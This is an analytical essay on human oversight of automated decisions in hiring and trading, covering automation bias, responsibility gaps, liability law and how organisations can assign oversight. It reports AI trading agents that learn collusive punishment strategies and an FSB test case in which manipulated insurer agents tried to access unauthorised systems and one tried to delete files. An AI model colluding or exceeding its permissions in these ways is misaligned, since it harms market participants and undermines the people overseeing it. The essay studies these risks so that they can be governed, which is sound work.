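Field evidence is scarce, but the most useful recent study has more encouraging results. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 20 suitable people. An AI tool first offers a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can use or skip. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from the search results.

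The study divides the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means the rates were equal, and a lower ratio means men had an advantage.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiter's own search, skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter used the list, then searched | 0.85 |
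| Of these, candidates from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the AI would have alone, and a slightly more balanced group than recruiters who skipped it. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when people and AI together do better than either could alone, and regard it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Jobindex seems to have achieved it on this one measure.

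The recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. They may have used it more for jobs with a better balance of candidates. The AI's choices were slightly more balanced for those jobs (0.71, against 0.70 for all jobs), which could explain part of the difference. The paper's text also gives the gap between the two groups as 0.063, although its averages differ by only 0.041. Kaya works for Jobindex.

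The finding that recruiters improved on the AI's list doesn't depend on that comparison, and it involves a much larger gap. But it concerns gender balance and provides little evidence about quality, because Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. Women were still under-represented in 85% of job categories.

Jobindex's recruiters could add people the AI had left out, which many reviewers of a shortlist cannot do. The people they found this way were the most balanced group. The recruiters also had time to look, viewing an average of 106 CVs per job. The recruiter in the earlier example sees only the 120 files that a tool has advanced, so she cannot add anyone it left out, however carefully she reads.

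### Why people defer to a system

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and check it less than one otherwise would. Research on it usually starts from a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which connected it with complacency, a decline in how well people monitor an automated system. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the two separately.

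Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias produces errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A recruiter might never open a good application because the software did not highlight it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The recruiter might follow the software's advice to reject an applicant for lack of experience, even though the résumé in front of her lists five years of it.

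Workload is one cause of complacency among reviewers. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A recruiter who must also schedule interviews and answer managers' emails has less attention left for checking scores.

Time pressure plausibly makes this worse. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute per qualified candidate to imitate real screening, because hurried people may rely on mental shortcuts. But every participant had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

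Reliable tools can also make people careless. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, and benefited more from a lower-quality one. If a tool errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer will on average see 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, and checking soon feels pointless. Her 30% catch rate might then fall, so the bottom row of the table on error rates may overstate her performance.

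Finally, people who see the system's answer before forming their own view may be influenced by it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Expertise does not prevent reviewers from being swayed by wrong automated suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. An experienced recruiter may therefore be influenced nearly as easily as a new one, and she rarely learns that a candidate she rejected would have been good at the job.

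### Supervisors who watch for rare failures

People who supervise automated trading have to watch for rare failures, often while doing other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had to handle other tasks at the same time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* says that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent it. A trading firm could do this by having a trader handle part of a large order that an algorithm works through over a day, but not with an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second.

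Automatic alerts reduce the need to watch constantly, but they can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because most alerts are false. Suppose a trading desk's software checks 20,000 events a day, ten of which are real problems. If it flags nearly all of the ten and only 1% of the normal events, it still produces about 200 false alerts and ten true ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 95% of the time while missing every real problem.

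The firm can reduce false alerts by making the software less sensitive, but it may miss some real problems. Investigating all 210 alerts for five minutes each would take more than 17 hours a day, so one person could not do it.

There is little direct evidence from trading desks. Much of the research on how people monitor automation comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and none of the experiments described above used traders. The Citigroup trader who overrode 711 warnings without reading all of them behaved as alert fatigue would predict, but the missing price data and the design of the warning box also contributed to the failure. One failure also can't show how often supervisors catch a problem in time, which a trading firm would have to measure on its own desks.

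### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including 23 laws or bills, and found that they depended on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

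He first argues that most people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges have made the opposite mistake, often overriding a risk tool's advice to release a defendant. They also made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about White defendants with the same score.

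Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, or when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. If a hiring tool gives a plausible reason for each score, recruiters may stop reading the applications themselves.

Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court warned that such tools could be biased but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use the score if it doesn't affect sentences, and that if it does, its errors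 affect them too.

The same thing could happen to an employer. Suppose its recruiters get 8.5% of decisions wrong without software. The employer would not replace them with software that gets 10% wrong, but it agrees to buy the software because a person will review every decision. If the reviewer performs as in the first example, the error rate rises to 8.8%, so the promise of review has led the employer to a slightly worse result.

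Green argues that oversight rules also shift accountability from the leaders who choose an algorithm to front-line staff who have little power over it. In the employer's case, the manager who bought a tool that made 100 errors could blame the reviewer for missing 70 of them.

Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If a tool needs frequent overrides, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them.

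His first claim seems too strong as a general rule. He acknowledges one counter-example, a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The recruiters at Jobindex also improved on their AI's list, at least in gender balance. His survey is from 2021, and much of his evidence on overrides comes from courts and policing, where the decisions differ a good deal from shortlisting.

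The second claim, that organisations rely on human review without measuring it, is harder to dismiss because it can be true even if some reviewers do catch errors. Under New York City's law, for instance, an employer can claim an exemption on the grounds that its managers play the main role, and nobody has to show that those managers catch any errors.

Public approval would be hard to require of private employers, because their applicants have no vote on the choice of software. Evidence would be easier to require, since an employer could test its reviewers on past applications with known mistakes before relying on them.

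### Designs that might help

A common suggestion is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score, so that they can't anchor on it. This is sensible in principle, but none of the three hiring studies compared judgements recorded before and after seeing the score for the same decision. The Joint Research Centre's participants stated which qualities they valued before they saw any recommendation, and they followed the AI much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this may not be the reason.

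Even if judging first does make reviewers more independent, it could raise both rates in the model. They would catch more of the tool's errors but also overturn more of its correct decisions, as the professionals in Italy and Germany seem to have done. At Jobindex, recruiters who saw the AI's list before searching for themselves got the most balanced results. The best order may depend on whether the reviewer is judging one applicant or searching for more applicants.

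The evidence that training helps reviewers is weak. In half of Wilson and colleagues' design, participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those used in workplace bias training, before screening résumés. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by up to 13%, but the researchers describe this as a trend, and the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The test also did not teach participants how to spot a tool's mistakes. Green reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output.

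Regular feedback may be more promising. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, but participants had asked for feedback, and it's hard to see how reviewers could improve without learning which of their overrides were right. The feedback would have to continue, because its effects may fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

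Correcting the tool can work better than warning its users. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender from the model's inputs eliminated the gender bias in participants' choices, while a warning about the generic model did not stop participants from following it. Removing nationality worked less well, because participants still preferred applicants from their own country.

Another option is to have people review only the cases in which the tool's result is uncertain. The EDPS recommends that systems pass complex or unclear cases, such as a benefits claim with conflicting income records, to a person. In a lending case study, the German research institute HIIG likewise describes human judgement as indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

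Suppose the tool with 100 errors in 1,000 decisions marks 200 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 60 of the errors. The reviewer from the first example reviews only those 200. She corrects 18 errors and introduces about three new ones, which leaves 85, or 8.5%. That is slightly better than the 8.8% she achieved by reviewing all 1,000, and she reviews only a fifth as many decisions. If she uses some of the time saved to read each file more carefully and catches 60% of the errors among the 200, the final rate falls to 6.7%.

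This works only if the tool's errors are concentrated in the cases it marks. If the 200 decisions contained only 20 errors, as a random selection would, her review would leave an error rate of 9.8%. The EDPS warns that systems often can't reliably detect their own limits. For example, a tool that misreads résumés with an unusual layout but assigns high confidence to the results would never send those applicants to her.

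The ICO would treat the 800 decisions that nobody reviewed as solely automated, so a UK employer that used routing would owe those applicants the legal safeguards even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

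## Harm that no person intended or foresaw

A reviewer can correct an automated decision only if something about it looks wrong. Trading algorithms could do harm through orders that all look normal, and some have learned to do so in simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes simulated algorithms that came to earn profits close to a cartel's, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. If this happened in a real market, other investors would lose money, and it would be hard to identify anyone who had intended the loss.

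### Why holding back pays

In the simulated market, two informed traders know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys less as the price rises. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders, which it cannot tell apart. Each period starts with a new asset.

The two informed traders make money by buying when the asset is worth more than its price. But their buying pushes the price up, so each trader's order makes the other's purchases more expensive. As a simplified example, suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual and each share either trader buys raises the price by one cent.

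| | Shares each buys | Price rises by | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | $8 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | $6 | $1,800 |
| One cheats | 450 and 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Together they earn the most if both hold back, but each can earn more by cheating while the other holds back, so the arrangement is unstable. A human cartel deals with this by agreeing to hold back and punishing anyone who cheats. Cheating today may not be worth it if it means that everyone competes tomorrow.

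The people on the other side of these trades lose $3,200 in total when the two compete and $3,600 when they hold back. Holding back also makes the price a worse guide to the asset's value, because the price rises by $6 instead of $8 when the value has risen by $12.

### How the algorithms learned it

Dou and colleagues gave the informed traders' job to programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. With 15 order sizes and 3,100 situations, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

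new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

The last term makes the program take future profits into account. At first the program mostly tries orders at random, and later it nearly always picks the order with the highest estimate. Nothing in the table represents a rival, and the program has no information that one exists. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods.

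When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. After a moderate price move, both placed small orders. After a large one, which usually resulted from aggressive trading, both traded aggressively for a period or two and then went back to small orders. They closed about 75% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits and earned about 10% more than competing traders would. To check that the punishment mattered, the researchers hid the previous price from the programs. The programs could then no longer detect cheating, and the extra profit disappeared.

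Heavy random trading made the previous price a poor indicator of what the other program had done, so neither program learned to punish the other. They still earned extra profits because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order loses a lot of money if noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The program then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. If a large order does well by luck, the estimate becomes too high, but the program repeats the order and corrects the error. Both programs therefore trade too cautiously, which raises profits for both. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, it made more money that period and the other did not react.

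Dou and colleagues call the learned punishment collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the timid trading collusion through "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025) objects in an opinion column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves deny there was one. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and "collusion" is a particularly odd name for two programs that each trade too timidly to compete. But other investors lose the same amount of money whatever the behavior is called.

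### How far this carries over to real markets

The researchers call their study a proof of concept, and it appeared as a working paper without peer review. Its simulations do not show that trading firms' algorithms collude today. The researchers want later work to use trading environments estimated from real data.

The main results involve two informed traders, but real markets usually have more. Extra profits shrank as the researchers added traders, up to nine. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes another model in which five competitors were enough to bring prices to the competitive level, though it also cites work in which adding agents did not always help.

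The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods for their behavior to stabilize. Even 20 million periods would take nearly eight months of continuous trading at one trade a second, and a real market would change in that time. Newer methods may be much faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites research on product pricing in which a modern method reached above-competitive prices with far less training than Q-learning needs.

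Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones, so slow learning need not be an obstacle. But those simulated markets contain only rivals that the fund has designed itself. The simulations mostly don't show whether two algorithms trained separately would hold back when they met. However, the extra profits appeared across a wide range of settings, and programs that could observe more of the market's history got better at punishing rivals that stopped holding back.

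### Traders built on language models

Large profits alone cannot show whether algorithms are punishing each other or merely trading cautiously. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) introduces a test for this. The test copies a running market, forces one trader in the copy to cheat once, and compares the other trader's reaction with what it does in the original.

Their Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, yet the rival did not react to cheating and cheating was profitable, which fits the timidity explanation. When there was little random trading, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. Their market has no investors who ignore news. Dou and colleagues also found that punishment did not emerge when such investors were scarce, so the two results are compatible.

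Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself. In one market it learned to order exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. This earned it about 1.15 times the competitive profit, roughly what a full cartel would earn. But this was just a profitable habit, since the model did not respond to cheating at all and traded the same way when it was the only informed trader. GPT-5.5, which the researchers prompted without further training, traded close to the competitive level.

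In a separate pricing game, the small model learned to punish price cuts in only four of nine runs when the researchers trained it against a rival that cheated, and its punishment deterred only large cuts. Most of the prompted agents that wrote about price wars in their notes never waged one. On this evidence, such a note in a firm's logs would be a poor guide to what the system did, though an investigator might treat it as a confession.

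Prices are not a reliable sign of collusion either, because a price above the competitive level may mean only that the agents are bad at trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment with language models as 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The competitive price was $2, and the human traders had reached $2.03 by the fifth round. Agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $2.24 and made about four trades instead of the ideal six. Agents built on GPT-5.4 often improved their offers one cent at a time and never closed the deal. By comparison, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 study in which traders who bid at random did nearly as well as people, as long as a rule stopped them from trading at a loss.

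Agents that can send each other messages, unlike those that can't, could explicitly agree on something. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers in a market that allowed explicit communication. Sellers built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more willing to compromise with buyers than those built on GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, but the difference suggests that a firm could change how its agent treats other traders just by switching models.

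### Offences that need an intention or an agreement

Competition law mostly requires an agreement, and much of the law on market manipulation requires intent, but algorithms that learn by themselves may cause harm without either.

Manipulation can also emerge from learning. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by a kind of artificial selection, to search for profitable trades in a simulated market. It learned to manipulate the market, although he had not designed it to. The table compares how some of the main rules would apply to an algorithm that learns to place misleading orders and to two algorithms that learn to hold back.

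| Rule | What the authorities must show | Learned misleading orders | Learned holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures markets | intent to cancel an order before execution | hard to prove, since no person may have had that intent | does not apply |
| Section 1 of the US Sherman Act | a contract, combination or conspiracy | does not apply to one firm acting alone | hard to prove, since nobody agreed to anything |
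| Article 101 of the EU treaty | an agreement or concerted practice that aims to restrict competition or has that effect | does not apply to one firm acting alone | hard to prove, for the same reason |
| Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation | orders likely to give misleading signals or to secure an abnormal or artificial price | probably covered | doubtful, since the orders are genuine |

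Article 101 covers effects on competition, but only if the firms coordinated in some way. The Market Abuse Regulation goes further by letting a regulator sanction a firm for misleading orders without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. If an algorithm learns to place fake buy orders, their effect on other traders may be enough for a sanction. However, EU law requires member states to impose criminal penalties for serious manipulation only when it is intentional.

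Extending the effects test to cover traders who hold back would be difficult. A trader who buys 300 shares when she could have bought 400 has sent no false signal, and she may just be cautious. Punishing her would in effect require firms to trade more aggressively. Learned punishment is a better target because it deters a rival from competing, but a regulator would need something like Tran and Yu's test to find it. Running that test requires copies of both firms' algorithms, and neither firm normally has the other's.

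Dou and colleagues warn that rules limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity may prevent punishment but make timidity worse.

### The programmer's state of mind

Courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute about cryptocurrency.

Quoine ran an exchange and was also its main market maker. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer retrieve prices from other exchanges, and the platform ran short of orders. On 19 April the platform automatically flagged two customers who had borrowed ether and might not be able to repay it, then bought ether for them at the best price available.

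The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written most of its software. He had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software would keep working if it found too few orders to copy. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether at that price, for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04, it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

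Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the code. It asked whether he knew, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

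The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. It added that such software does only what its programmer has told it to do. A Q-learning program that has finished experimenting is also deterministic, but no programmer chose its outputs. If a court asked why the program had bought 300 shares, its developer could say only that 300 had the highest estimate in the table.

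Parts of the majority's approach still work. The programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. A court could similarly ask whether a developer knew, or should have known, that her training method tends to produce collusive behaviour. A developer's denial would have been fairly believable in 2020, but it is less believable now because economists have since published the mechanism.

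The court also took into account anything the programmer or the person running the software learned before the contract was made. Someone who discovers that an algorithm has learned to punish competitors and leaves it running has chosen to let it continue, even if she played no part in teaching it.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Anyone would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate was an error, and Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. His test does not depend on how the software came to behave as it did, so it could apply more easily to learned behaviour. But it works best for glaring errors, because a reasonable trader would see nothing odd in an order for 300 shares.

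None of this settles how a criminal court would treat a learned strategy. *Quoine* was about whether a contract was valid, and showing that a developer should have known something does not prove that she intended it. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had seen this problem coming. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

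1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can know how it will behave.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so its makers and operators cannot, in principle, fully predict or control it.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm that such behaviour causes.
4. Society will go on using these machines, so it will face harms for which nobody is responsible.

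The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. People are often responsible for harms they could predict only in general terms. The owner of an aggressive dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing whom the dog would bite. In the same way, a developer may be responsible for a harmful order even though nobody can predict every order a learning algorithm will send. The argument is strongest the first time a type of harm occurs, if no reasonable developer had thought of it.

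Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that there are several responsibility gaps, with different causes and remedies. Suppose a hiring model trained on a company's past hires learns to mark down career breaks, although they don't predict job performance. This lowers many women's scores, and nobody at the vendor or the employer knows.

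| Gap | What is missing | Two trading algorithms that punish competition | The hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | someone who deserves blame | nobody wanted or expected the strategy | nobody meant to disadvantage women |
| Moral accountability | someone who can explain her actions to those affected | no trader can tell an investor why she got a worse price | the hiring manager can offer only a score |
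| Public accountability | someone who can explain the decision to a public body | neither firm can explain its algorithm's conduct to the regulator | the employer cannot explain the pattern to a court |
| Active responsibility | someone who sees it as her job to prevent the harm | nobody tests for learned collusion | vendor and employer each assume that the other tests for bias |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write about public accountability mainly with government agencies in mind. Applying it to private firms extends the idea slightly, but this makes sense for firms that must answer to a regulator. A single case can also have some gaps and not others. If the vendor's engineer found the problem with career breaks and said nothing, the engineer would be to blame, but the rejected applicant might still get no explanation.

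### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that better-designed systems can narrow all four gaps by keeping people in *meaningful human control*. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had set out the idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It concerns the whole system, including the people who design and deploy it, whereas meaningful human involvement concerns a single decision. Meaningful human control has two conditions.

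*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others could rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

The trading algorithm responds very well to its owner's wish for profit. Its owner presumably also has reason not to suppress competition, but the algorithm does not respond to that reason because its reward consists only of profit. Whether it fails the tracking condition therefore depends on whose reasons count and which ones, since an illegal cartel would satisfy the condition if profit were the only reason that counted.

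Tracing may also fail. The developer may understand Q-learning but not know that it can produce punishment, while the manager who approved the algorithm may know cartel law but not the method. The condition requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge. A firm could fix this by teaching the manager what such algorithms have done in simulations.

In the hiring example, the employer wants people who will do the job well, but the model scores applicants by how closely they resemble people the employer hired before. Tracking fails where the two differ, as with applicants who have taken career breaks. Tracing fails if the vendor's engineer understands only the model and the hiring manager understands only how the employer uses its scores.

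A person could approve every decision without satisfying either condition. A trader who clicked "OK" on every order for 300 shares would still not know that the algorithm was holding back. A system can also satisfy both conditions with nobody in the loop, if someone understood it well and built it to respond to the right reasons. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for measuring control, since neither sets a threshold for understanding or responsiveness.

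### Three replies to the gap

One reply is that the firm knowingly took the risk. It could have used an algorithm with fixed rules, but it chose one that learns because it expected to earn more, so it cannot use the unpredictability of the results as an excuse. This reply closes the culpability gap when the type of harm was foreseeable and the firm did little to prevent it. It also gives someone a reason to look for the harm in advance, which supports active responsibility. However, it does not give anyone an explanation, and the culpability gap remains if the firm took sensible precautions against everything it could reasonably have expected.

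Learned collusion between trading algorithms is harder for a firm to detect than bias in a hiring model. An employer can check for bias by comparing men's and women's results in its own records. A trading firm that tests only its own algorithm may find nothing wrong, because the harm depends on how a competitor's algorithm responds.

Another reply is that organisations can answer for harm even when no individual can. At Knight Capital, it made more sense to blame the firm than any one employee. A company can keep records, give reasons, change its practices and pay. Doing so closes the public accountability gap, and can partly close the culpability gap if people accept that a company can deserve blame. A company can also give a rejected applicant an explanation, although one from a legal department may not satisfy her. But a company cannot explain what nobody in it understands, and in the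 trading case each of the two companies knows only half of what happened.

Lawyers often prefer strict liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it without proof of fault. Disparate impact claims are close to strict liability because they require no proof of intent, but California's AB 316 only stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense.

Strict liability compensates victims, which is often what they need most, but a lack of compensation isn't one of the four gaps. A firm can pay under strict liability without accepting blame or explaining what happened. Still, the prospect of paying encourages the firm to make someone responsible for preventing harm, which indirectly narrows the active responsibility gap.

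It would also be hard to use against learned collusion. In the invented trading example, an investor who sold ten shares got $20 less because the two algorithms held back. To claim the $20, she would have to show that the price should have been $2 higher, which would require knowing how both algorithms worked. A regulator could more easily collect the money for all investors, but only if it found the collusion first.

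### When the nearest person takes the blame

The responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame for a harm. Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an accident absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

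One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room light suggested that the valve was shut, but it indicated only that the system had signaled it to shut. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at manual flying in such conditions.

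The "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues described in the Uber case is much the same idea. Elish also explains why it recurs. Control moves to the automated system and its designers, but public and legal ideas of responsibility still focus on the person at the controls.

In hiring, the obvious person to blame is the recruiter who has ten seconds per file to confirm a tool's rejections. If the tool turns out to mark applicants down for career breaks, the employer can truthfully say that a person approved every rejection. But lack of time and automation bias made her unlikely to object, and she could not have seen the pattern in individual files. Her name is still on the decisions, while the applicants' records may not name the people who chose the training data.

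On a trading desk, the person blamed for such harm would probably be whoever was monitoring the algorithm. If two algorithms learned to punish competition, that person would have seen normal orders, normal prices and no alerts. A regulator under pressure to find a culprit could still point out that this person's job was to watch the algorithm.

Some people who say they are scapegoats are partly to blame. The Citigroup trader was careless, so some of the blame was fair, even though the firm's controls should have stopped the order. How much blame a person deserves depends on what they could see, how long they had to act and whether anyone would have backed them if they had stopped the system. The recruiter with ten seconds per file deserves less blame on at least two of these counts, both of which the employer controlled.

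## How an organisation can assign oversight and keep it effective

The employer chose the screening tool and the workload that left the recruiter ten seconds per file. It could have given the job of supervising the tool to people with enough time and authority. That is easier if the employer divides oversight into separate tasks, because nobody in HR can tell from "HR oversees the tool" what they are supposed to do.

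The table lists eight tasks in roughly the order an organisation would take them on. A written policy is weak evidence that a task is being done, so the second column gives evidence that would be hard to produce if nobody were doing it.

| Task | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| List the decisions the system makes | a random set of past outcomes contains no type of decision that the list omits |
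| Set authority limits | each limit has a written reason, and test cases beyond it fail |
| Define triggers for human approval | planted test cases reach a person, who rejects the bad ones |
| Name an owner with power to stop the system | the owner, or a deputy, stops it quickly in an unannounced drill |
| Log decisions | an outsider can reconstruct an old decision from the log alone |
| Sample outcomes | reviewers find known errors that someone has mixed into the sample |
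| Handle appeals | some appeals succeed, and each success leads to a search for similar cases |
| Re-authorise after changes | every change in the system's version history has a matching approval |

### Decisions and limits

Listing the decisions is hard because software decides many things that people often don't think of as decisions. An employer might write that its tool "ranks applicants". In the invented example where a recruiter opened only the top 120 of 1,000 files, that entry would leave out the 880 rejections that followed from the ranking. The employer could test its list by picking 50 past applicants at random and working out what determined each one's outcome.

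For an AI agent, the list should start from what its permissions allow, because its instructions cover only its intended tasks. An agent set up to answer questions about invoices may also have permission to pay them.

Authority limits then set which of these decisions the system may make alone. In trading, they mostly restrict amounts and prices. An employer could instead restrict the type of decision. For example, the tool could advance any applicant and reject those who fail a knock-out question, but a recruiter would have to make every other rejection.

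### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on adopting AI on 15 October 2026. The guidance is voluntary, and firms can adapt it to their size and to the risk of each use. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four of the guidance's twelve practices apply to the whole organisation: strategic direction and oversight, governance and accountability, AI risk management, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight apply to particular systems, from selection to daily use, and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data governance, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

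According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses.

The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that an agent could need human approval for high-risk actions, for steps outside its original scope, or for transactions above a certain value, with two people approving the largest. The draft does not give any amounts.

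Suppose a fund's agent can place orders of up to $100,000 by itself, while larger orders need one approval and those above $1m need two. Eleven orders of $95,000 come to $1.045m, but none of them needs approval. The thresholds therefore have to apply to the day's running total, as a good trading cap does. Risk also depends on more than value, so the fund might require approval for the agent's first trade in any new type of asset, however small, because nobody has yet seen how the agent handles that type.

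A firm should enforce its limits and triggers through permissions, because an agent may not follow its instructions. DIGIT describes a case study from the guidance in which, during testing, people could manipulate a large life insurer's AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent cannot delete files if its account lacks permission to do so, even if someone persuades it to try.

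### Should firms treat agents as employees?

The FSB's draft proposed that, as firms use more agents, they should adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version removed this advice and, according to CNA, instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The idea of treating an agent like a new employee had some merit. Firms already know how to give a new employee a manager, a job description, a spending limit and restricted access, and to revoke that access when she leaves. An agent needs all of these. The comparison also rightly places liability with the firm, because blaming a new employee is a weak defence for an employer.

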